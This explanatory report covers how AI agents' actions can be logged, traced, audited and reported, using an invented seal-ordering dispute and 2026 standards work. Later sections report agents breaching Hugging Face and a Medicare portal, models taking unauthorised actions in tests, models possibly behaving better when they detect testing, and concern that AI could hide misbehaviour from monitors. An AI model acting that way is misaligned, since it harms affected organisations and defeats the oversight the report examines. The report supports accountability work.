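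Europe will soon provide a better test. From 9 December, providers will be strictly liable for destroying individuals' personal files but not for destroying companies' records. If liability changes how providers behave, they should add safeguards first to agents that handle personal files. Providers that sell the same agent to everyone may improve it for businesses too. That would make the effect harder to detect, but it would also give companies some of the protection they lack under the law.

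## Logs and traces of what agents did

Resolving a dispute over an agent's mistake often depends on records that one of the parties kept. Flanagan suggests that the most compelling reason to identify an agent is to work out who is liable when something goes wrong. But identifying the agent does little to settle liability unless somebody can also show what it was asked to do, what it was allowed to do and what it did.

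### Logs, traces and audit trails

A log is a list of events that one system recorded, usually with times. The parts marketplace might record that someone signed in to the pump firm's account at 10:02 and placed an order at 10:04. That is useful for finding out what happened on the marketplace, but an agent's task usually runs through several systems.

A trace links the events from those systems. The program that starts the task creates a random identifier and sends it with each request. Every program that handles a request writes the identifier into its records, with a reference to the step that caused the request. Anyone who has all the records can rebuild the task as a tree, with the manager's instruction at the top and the searches and orders below it. If one program drops the identifier, the tree breaks at that point.

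An audit trail here means a trace that outsiders can rely on even if they distrust the people who kept it. It must show who was acting for whom and with what permission, and outsiders must be able to tell whether anyone has altered it. Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms company Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT propose a design for such trails in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026). They note that the web's existing method of passing trace identifiers would need extending to cover identity, delegation and permissions. They also argue that an agent's records of itself can be useful to its operator but can't prove anything to a third party.

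### What a useful record contains

When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can often reproduce the failure by running it again with the same input. This works less well for agents. A language model may respond differently the second time, the provider may have replaced the model, and the web page that misled the agent may have changed. An agent's log therefore has to include more detail from the original run than an ordinary program's log does.

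| What to record | In the seal order | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the model was shown | The manager's request, the agent's standing instructions and the supplier's page | Did the agent misread a correct page, or follow a wrong one? |
| The tool it called, and the input | "Place order", with a part number and quantity | What did the agent try to do? |
| Whose authority it had | The pump firm's, up to $2,000, until Friday | Was the agent allowed to do it? |
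| Which model and settings | The model's version and the tools it could use | Could other users have the same problem? |
| The result | The supplier accepted the order | Did the attempt succeed? |

A record of what the model was shown is most important when a prompt injection caused the action. If hidden instructions on a supplier's page led the agent to buy a different part, the tool calls show only the purchase. The agent's explanation can't reliably replace a copy of the page, because the reasons a model gives don't always match what led it to act.

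Permissions can change during a task, so the record should also include their history. Suppose the agent spends $1,900 at 11:50, and the manager raises its limit from $1,000 to $2,000 at noon. Anyone checking the settings that afternoon would wrongly conclude that the agent had stayed within its limit. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording each change separately, with the old permission, the new one, what triggered the change and who made it.

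The team behind Kubo, a product for managing Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many computers), lacked these details when it began running an AI agent on its own systems and saw signs that the agent had changed something. Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) reports that the log showed only that a certain service account had made a request at a certain time.

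The team found two causes. First, it had set the log to record who made each request, when, and what kind of request it was, but not the content. An investigator could learn that the agent had updated a program's configuration, but not which value it had changed. Many Kubernetes users keep similar settings to save storage. Second, several agent tasks shared one account, so they all appeared in the log under the same name. The team could record more detail in future by changing a setting, but it couldn't add the missing identities to old records. Kubo's makers sell tools for this kind of work, so the story also serves as advertising, though it is unflattering enough that they are less likely to have invented it.

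### A wrong order across two companies

Better settings would be enough if one firm handled the whole task. Suppose instead that the pump firm's agent passes the job to a sub-agent run by a sourcing company, which finds parts for hundreds of small firms. The manager asked for 40 mm seals, but a week later a box of 45 mm seals arrives. They were made to measure and can't be returned.

| Party | What its log contains | What its log leaves out |
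|---|---|---|
| Pump firm | The manager's request for 40 mm seals, and a message to the sourcing company under job number 118 | What the sourcing company's agent did next |
| Sourcing company | A request with its own reference, A-72, the catalogue pages its agent read, and an order for 45 mm seals | What the manager originally asked for |
| Supplier | Order 5531 for 45 mm seals, from the sourcing company's account | Which firm the seals were for |
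| Pump firm's bank | A payment of $1,900 to the sourcing company | What the payment was for |

Each log may be accurate, but nothing connects job 118 to A-72 or A-72 to order 5531. If the sourcing company bought seals for six customers that morning, an investigator would have to match the records by time and price. A shared trace identifier would fix this.

But it might not settle the dispute. Suppose the pump firm's log shows that its agent asked for 40 mm seals, while the sourcing company's log shows a request for 45 mm. Both companies have an interest in the answer, and either could have edited its log. If the pump firm's agent had signed its request with a cryptographic key, the sourcing company could produce a signed request for 45 mm as evidence that the agent had asked for that size. If it couldn't produce one, its account would look much weaker.

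Kühlewind and Birkholz use a similar example, in which someone asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three agents took part, belonging to the traveller, a booking agency and an airline, and the traveller can't tell which one to blame. Their design would have each party record its own part in one of four kinds of record, all carrying the same trace identifier:

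- An interaction record would hold the manager's request for 40 mm seals and any later approvals.
- A delegation record would show that the pump firm's agent gave the sourcing agent authority to spend up to $2,000 before Friday.
- An authorization transition record would show any change to that limit.
- An action record would show the order for 45 mm seals, who placed it and on whose behalf.

Ideally, the action record comes from the system that received the order. The supplier's record of what arrived is better evidence than an agent's report of what it sent, because the supplier's record doesn't depend on the agent's description of the request.

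The design needs the cooperation of everyone in the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a browser cookie or an API key (a password for software) instead of a modern access token (Sweeney, 2026). Many agents log in that way today. If the sourcing agent used a shared password at the supplier's website, the pump firm might not appear in the supplier's record, even if everyone else kept careful records.

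### Records that are hard to alter

A hash chain makes it easier to detect changes to old records. It uses the same kind of fingerprint that ties an AP2 payment to its checkout. Each new fingerprint in the chain comes from applying a hash function, H, to both the latest record, *r*, and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

If someone changes the third record from "40 mm" to "45 mm", the third fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But a firm that controls the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints. The chain becomes useful to outsiders when the firm regularly gives someone else the latest fingerprint. If the pump firm does this at midnight, it can't secretly change Monday's records on Tuesday, but it could still rewrite Monday morning's records that afternoon.

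Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), an IETF project, replaces this informal arrangement with a standard one. Whoever makes a record signs it and sends it, or just its fingerprint, to a transparency service. The service adds the entry to a list that only grows and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the receipt can later prove that the record existed in that form when the service registered it. These services usually arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so checking one record among a million takes only about 20 fingerprints.

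A receipt doesn't show that a record is true or that every event was recorded. If the sourcing company's software writes "45 mm" when the request was for 40 mm, the transparency service will preserve the mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz would add attestation, which is evidence of which software made the record and how it was configured at the time. That would make it harder to use doctored logging software. They would also let cautious users register records with several transparency services, in case one is dishonest or compromised.

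They also describe a simpler option, in which each company keeps its own store and sends copies of its records to the company it is dealing with. This relies more on the companies' honesty than an independent store would, but it would help the pump firm, because the sourcing company could not change its version without contradicting the copy it had already sent.

### How mature the tools are

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common way to report what it is doing. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the things programs report, such as the model used or the tool called. Without them, one product might record a "tool call" and another a "function request", and software that reads both products' logs would have to handle both terms. A group within the project has been working on conventions for generative AI since April 2024.

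The conventions already cover much of what an agent's record needs. According to Greptime (2026), which makes a database for such records, one release added details of tool calls, the next added MCP, and another distinguished calls to an agent running elsewhere from work inside the same program. The last distinction would help in the seal dispute, because the pump firm's trace could show where the task left the firm's systems.

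OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are not yet stable, though. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers individual calls to a model, both list their status as "Development". In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they had no official release there by 21 August.

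OpenTelemetry's field names can still change. One release replaced the field for the AI system with one for its provider, so a search for the old name would miss newer records. The project tells existing tools to keep using the older names by default and offer the new ones as an option, so two companies could both follow OpenTelemetry and still produce records with different field names. This is a bigger problem for an investigator combining records from four firms than for a single firm, whose engineers can update everything together.

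The conventions also leave the content of prompts and answers out of the record unless the user chooses to include it, according to the online lesson *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*. This default is sensible for privacy, but it means that a trace can follow the conventions and still lack the most important evidence in a case of prompt injection. The lesson recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the trace.

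Firms don't have to wait for a stable version. Monitoring products such as Datadog and Honeycomb can already display agents' traces, and customers have good reason to pay for them because traces help engineers find out why an agent is slow, expensive or wrong. But the customer normally decides what to record, how long to keep it and who may see it. A supplier in a dispute with the pump firm has no account with the firm's monitoring company, so it can't look up the traces itself.

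Tamper-evident records, the outsiders' tool, have a published standard, while the standard for insiders' tools is still in development. Firms can readily buy the insiders' tools, though, and have an immediate reason to use them. The IETF published SCITT's basic design, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025), as a proposed standard in June 2026. The standard interface for using a transparency service was still in final editing that month, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. SCITT was designed for supply chains, for uses such as proving where a piece of software came from. It doesn't define what an agent's record should contain or how to connect one company's records to another's.

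### The IETF session on auditing agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to fill that gap. In May 2026 they proposed a working group called AUDIT. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested an exploratory "Birds of a Feather" session and expected about 100 people. Kühlewind explained that existing logs, tracing systems and permission systems each capture part of what happened, but offer no common way to connect a user's intention to an agent's actions across organisations. The request was declined on 6 July (IETF, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026).

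The session went ahead at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November. The IETF agenda allowed 90 minutes, a third of it for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of detailed solutions. Speakers were to present three use cases:

- Jonathan Rosenberg covered end users, who might want to check what a chain of agents did for them.
- Warren Kumari covered companies that use agents to set up cloud computing services.
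- Nick Steele covered the auditing of audio and text, such as the conversation that led to an action.

The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated in May listed four products for the group to write: an overall architecture, standard formats for records, extensions to existing protocols so that trace information can travel with a request, and advice on running the system. The group would not write auditing policies or compliance rules. Even if it finished all four products, someone else would have to decide how long the sourcing company must keep its records and whether the pump firm may see them.

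The session was an early step, whatever attendees thought of the charter, because a show of hands at a Birds of a Feather session doesn't create a working group. Even when attendees strongly support forming one, they may not support its initial scope, as happened in July at a session on how agents communicate, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). The auditing design was still an individual draft in September, and Kühlewind and Birkholz call its sample field names placeholders.

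SCITT gives a rough idea of how long the rest could take. Its working group aimed to submit its architecture for approval by December 2023, and the IETF published it two and a half years later. AUDIT could be faster because it would reuse SCITT and OAuth, or slower because it has to connect many other standards. Companies can also adopt drafts, as they have with OpenTelemetry's conventions. But a firm can use those conventions on its own, whereas the pump firm gains little from passing on trace information that the sourcing company ignores.

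### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

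These duties were to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay also weakens the new product liability rules for now, because their presumption about missing logs applies only where the law already requires logging.

The pump firm's purchasing agent probably won't count as high-risk even then, since buying parts isn't on the Act's list. Where the logging duty does apply, it mainly serves the provider, the deployer and the authorities. Regulators can ask for the logs, but a supplier with a complaint has no general right to read them. Article 12 also doesn't require a particular format or protection against tampering, so a company could comply with a log that nobody else's software can read.

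Standards could supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, tells organisations to decide when their AI systems should keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the systems are in use. ISO and the European standards bodies have been working on a more specific standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A common standard would make regulators' checks easier, but it wouldn't by itself connect one company's traces to another's.

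US federal agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Zorz's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). This general duty would also cover systems on which agents run. Financial rules such as the EU's payment directive and America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act also require companies to show who authorised a transaction. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an ordinary log entry such as "payment executed" doesn't show this. AP2's signed mandates record who gave the authorisation, which is one reason payments are ahead of other uses in this respect. KuppingerCole's *Delegated Authority, Trust & Accountability* (2026), a conference talk description, goes too far in claiming that no agent log can show who allowed an action.

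### What records cost

Storing logs is cheap for many agents. Suppose the purchasing agent calls its model 60 times during a task and reads about 75,000 words, or 400 kilobytes of text, each time. A complete record takes up 24 megabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it for a year costs a little over half a cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that storage costs alone wouldn't stop a firm that saves $4 an order from keeping good records. Storage costs matter more when agents do millions of tasks worth a fraction of a cent each, or when the firm wants to search everything instantly, which costs much more than basic storage.

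CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends keeping only some records in fast, searchable storage. Others can go in cheaper storage, as long as investigators can retrieve them. Records that may serve as evidence need protection from changes. CISA also warns that a log can be useless in an investigation if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or contains only summaries.

Finding time to read the records is harder. Sixty calls of 75,000 words each come to 4.5 million words, or about 300 hours of reading at an ordinary speed. Most of that text is repeated from one call to the next, but reading even a tenth of it would take most of a working week, for a single order of seals. People will instead search for particular events or ask another AI to summarise the record. Under CISA's guidance, such summaries are derived data rather than authoritative records. The guidance says agencies should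 keep the link to the original so that someone can challenge the result, and have people review actions with serious consequences.

Privacy is a stronger objection to detailed records, because a full record of what an agent was shown can include medical details, private messages and passwords. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a fingerprint of a conversation with the transparency service and keeping the text elsewhere, so that the owner could delete the text without breaking the chain. If a record contains only a price, however, an outsider can calculate the fingerprint of every likely price and see which one matches, so the software has to add secret random data before computing the fingerprint.

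Trace identifiers can also reveal confidential information. If the pump firm's agent sends its full chain of steps to the sourcing company, that company may learn who else took part and roughly how large the job is, and could use this to guess how badly the firm needs the seals. The sourcing company has secrets too, such as its agent's instructions and how it ranks suppliers. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless code whenever a task passes to another organisation, or encrypting it so that only an auditor can read it. Both methods protect the companies, but somebody must then hold the key and agree to use it when the wrong seals arrive.

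These drawbacks are good reasons to limit what outsiders can see, but weaker reasons to keep no record, because a firm can store an encrypted copy and disclose only the entries relevant to a dispute. A firm may still cite privacy as a reason not to keep logs if it expects them to help the other side.

### Deploying with incomplete logs

Some firms deploy agents before they have adequate logs, as Kubo's makers did. Nobody has published a reliable count, but the O'Reilly article's claim that most deployments lack purpose-built tracing is plausible. Default settings often omit the content of requests, and an agent works just as well without a good log until something goes wrong. Missing logs therefore rarely hold up deployment, except perhaps in areas such as finance, where the law may forbid a transaction that nobody can account for.

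Logging now works better for the firm running an agent than for outsiders. A firm can buy a monitoring product today and follow its own agent's steps in some detail, though the field names may change. An outsider tracing a task through several companies usually has to ask each one for its records, match them by hand and trust that nobody has edited them. Payments are the main exception, because banks and processors keep their own records.

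Better internal logging tools alone are unlikely to close the gap. If OpenTelemetry declared its conventions stable, the pump firm would get tidier records of its own agent but would still depend on the sourcing company to say where the 45 mm came from. A large marketplace could change that sooner than the IETF could, by refusing orders from agents that don't pass on a trace identifier and a signed request.

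## Audits, outside testing and incident reports

A complete, tamper-proof log is of little use to a supplier if the company holding it won't share it or the supplier can't understand it. An auditor can help with both problems by examining an agent once on behalf of everyone who deals with it. How much the auditor learns depends largely on what the company lets them see.

### What an audit can examine

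Suppose the parts marketplace wants assurance before it lets a popular purchasing agent place orders without a person's approval. An auditor could review the provider's procedures, test the agent, or study records of its real work.

| What the auditor examines | Access needed | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Written policies, interviews with staff and a sample of records | Whether the provider tests new versions before release, as it claims | An agent that orders the wrong part even though everyone followed the procedure |
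| Behaviour in tests | The agent with its usual instructions, tools and permissions, and a safe imitation of a marketplace | How often it breaks a spending limit or obeys hidden text on a web page | Rare failures, and behaviour that differs outside tests |
| Records in use | Logs of real tasks, including what the model was shown | How often real orders went wrong, and often why | Anything that nobody recorded |

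Tests are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose one order in 500 goes badly wrong, as in the pump firm's example, and the auditor places 100 test orders. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

so the agent would get through with a perfect score about four times in five. The auditor would need about 1,500 test orders to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. Records of 100,000 real orders would contain about 200 bad ones, although somebody would still have to recognise them.

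A model may also behave better when there are signs that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

Records of real work avoid that problem but are the hardest to get. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that a company running agents for its users can usually see all their inputs and outputs. An auditor with that company's consent could learn a great deal, including private information about customers who never agreed to an audit. If users run agents on their own computers, there is no such company. The paper suggests that a bank or another service could demand proof of monitoring before it deals with the agent.

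### Certificates and tests of the agent

The certificates software companies commonly hold mainly cover procedures. In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy. One type of report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and another covers whether they worked over a period of months. For ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, a certifier checks that the organisation assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and corrects problems. A provider could pass both and still sell an agent that regularly buys the wrong seals, because neither sets a minimum level of performance for agents.

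Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that the Breeze agents from HubSpot, a maker of business software, had SOC 2 certification and that an outside firm had tried to break into the product. But HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results of that test. Its customers set up their own agents, choosing what triggers them and whether a person must approve their actions. HubSpot can't foresee every set-up, and the customer can't inspect the model, so an audit of either company alone would miss part of the agent.

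A newer scheme adds tests of the agent itself. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, offer a SOC 2 examination together with a certificate called AIUC-1. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, this includes technical testing every quarter. Repeating the tests matters because a provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Still, a product that changes weekly will change about a dozen times between tests, and a certificate helps the marketplace only if the tests covered making purchases.

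### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues studied 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For each one they looked for 45 pieces of information in public documents, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the results. They didn't test the agents, and they left out those built for a single field, such as legal analysis. Of the 30:

- 4 had a published safety evaluation of the agent, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
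- 25 had no published results from the developer's own safety tests.
- 3 had documented testing by a third party.
- 5 had no documented compliance certificate or standard.

Certificates are therefore much more common than published tests. Agents for businesses had the most safety information missing, about two thirds, compared with 44 per cent for chat agents. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had published safety evaluations, according to the AI Agent Index website.

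In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by testing only the underlying model. The pump firm's agent could use a well-tested model and still overspend if its developer gave it a badly designed payment tool.

These figures measure disclosure rather than safety. A developer might test thoroughly but show the results only to large customers, and some may have published more in the past year. But a small supplier that receives an order from an agent has only the public information. Fewer than a quarter of the developers replied to Staufer and colleagues, and only four sent substantive comments.

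### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A few developers let outsiders see much more. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has since looked more closely at Anthropic, which is therefore the best case for seeing what an outside reviewer can achieve. These reviews concern catastrophic risks, so they are little help in judging whether a purchasing agent will buy the right seals.

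On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

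The public version of Anthropic's report did not include some examples that the reviewers saw. Those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had more access for its next assessment, which looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they still didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

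METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on tasks with clear goals, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised the reviewers. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. The reviewers disclose that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

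The private evidence also mattered for Anthropic's claim about research speed. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it would have been more informative to say "about two".

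An audit can be useful even when its evidence is confidential. Shareholders, for example, don't see the working papers behind an audit of a company's accounts. But financial auditors follow common standards, and in the United States a public board inspects the audits of listed companies. Nobody has comparable authority to inspect METR's work, so readers mostly have to trust its judgment and its candour about what is missing.

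### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord initially set no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the same date.

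The controls are relevant to agents because one purpose, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. But the companies can hire auditors a month before they have the standards the auditors would presumably check, and each company may set its own minimum. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, since auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

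Almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the small number of signatories is less of a limitation than it might seem. Auditing those three companies would cover the models inside most agents, but not the tools, instructions and permissions that other companies add.

### Who may audit, and who pays

Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore make the same promise and get very different audits. One might hire specialists and open its records to them, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to check only a few of them.

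Expertise is also a problem. People who test models understand how they behave and how attackers manipulate them, while professional auditors know how to check controls and weigh evidence. Desai argues that neither background is enough for every part of the job. A team checking the purchasing agent would need someone who can design a realistic test and someone who can tell whether the provider has shared all its records.

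Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so stricter rules on who may audit could bring it business. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful rivals. Both have a commercial interest, but their worry is reasonable, because a developer that wants only to meet a deadline has no reason to pay extra for an auditor who is likely to find more.

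METR avoids part of this problem by not taking payment from Anthropic, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR depends on donors instead, and in late 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). That would pay for a few deep reviews, but not for audits of every company that sells agents.

An evaluator that takes no fees from a company isn't necessarily independent of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that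 it shares a building with employees of AI developers. Gyges thinks accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's autumn reviews weaken the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise the company, since its published conclusions were plainly less favourable than Anthropic's. The reviews don't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic still decided what METR could see and what the public could read.

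The comparison with banks also suggests that who pays matters less than who can end the arrangement. The main supervisor of American national banks gets most of its money from fees those banks must pay. It can still be strict because a bank that dislikes its findings can't dismiss it or stop paying.

### After a bad finding

An unfavorable audit can lead to a better report without changing anything else. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned changes, and METR issued an updated review to reflect them but advised readers to use the original review.

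The November reviews may have had a larger effect. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in a securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it didn't quite concede METR's point. The timing doesn't show that the review caused the announcement, but it is consistent with public criticism having some influence.

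Under the accord, the company's internal team handles the risks an auditor finds, and the board committee oversees the response. No outsider can order the company to delay a release or withdraw an agent. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Unless it does, a developer that rejects a finding mainly risks damaging its reputation and losing customers.

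Customers could have more influence over ordinary agents. If the parts marketplace accepted only agents with a current certificate, the provider would lose sales on the day its agent failed a test. That would give the provider a reason to fix the agent, but also to look for an easier test.

### Incidents as tests of the system

Several incidents in 2026 show how well people can detect and trace misbehaving agents without waiting for an audit.

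| Incident | How it came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | Investigators traced the agents to OpenAI | At most seven weeks before OpenAI announced its response |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, June | The government learned that an OpenAI agent was responsible | Two to four months |
| One of OpenAI's own published cases | OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it | 15 minutes to flag, then two and a half hours to stop |
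| Four break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic searched old transcripts | Six to eight months for the oldest |
| Test by the UK AI Security Institute, July | The institute, which was running the test, noticed | At most five weeks to publication |

The Hugging Face breach surprised officials, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The breach was relatively easy to trace because the victim was a technology company and the agents belonged to a large developer.

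The Medicare case is more worrying, even though the prime minister described the direct effects as minor. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government didn't hear about the June breach until September, so a public body responsible for sensitive health data was unaware of it for months. Agent IDs might have shortened that delay if the portal had required them, but somebody would still have had to notice the intrusion.

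By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month. In the fastest documented response, a person began reviewing the agent's conduct three minutes after the alert, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Rein (2026), *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. Stopping the agent took much longer than noticing the problem. Rein, who works at METR, thinks such incidents have been fairly easy to notice because current AI systems are bad at hiding what they do. That could change, so Rein wants developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most sensitive systems.

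OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so those cases can't show how many its monitoring missed. Anthropic's experience suggests that the number missed can depend on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. They came across that set while preparing material for METR, so the outside review helped to uncover an incident before METR had read anything.

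Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed. The review found no further incidents as serious as the four. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 years. An outside auditor with a few staff would also have to rely on AI to read the records, and would have to decide whether to trust the developer's own model to do it.

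The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed a problem that the developer hadn't reported. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the institute had the records because it was running the model itself. This is good evidence that outsiders can detect misbehaviour in tests they control, but little evidence that they could detect it in a company's ordinary operations.

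Testing also caused some of the harm. The agent that breached Hugging Face was being tested. Anthropic's four incidents happened during evaluations built by the same outside partner, which had accidentally left the models connected to the internet. The institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet but no longer does so. In both the partner's and the institute's tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards because the testers wanted to measure their full abilities. More outside testing could mean more accidents unless testers isolate their systems better. The rules for auditors would need to cover isolation as well as conflicts of interest.

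### Which incidents companies have to report

Existing laws would have required few of these disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. None of the break-ins clearly meets those conditions, and the developer is the first to judge whether an incident does.

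The European Union's AI Act is broader. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include injuries, serious harm to property and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. This category is the closest match to the Hugging Face breach, although lawyers could dispute whether the reporting duty covers a model that a company is still testing and hasn't released in Europe.

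The obvious rule for the Medicare breach is Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme, which requires an organisation to notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. This duty generally falls on whoever held the data, and an agency can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The company whose agent got in may know much sooner, but the scheme wasn't designed for cases where the intruder is a company that could report the breach itself.

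Anthropic notified everyone affected by its four incidents, and OpenAI published cases the public might otherwise never have heard of. These disclosures appear to have been largely voluntary. That is to the companies' credit, but it also means a less open developer could have kept quiet about many of the same events.

### Model deployment cards

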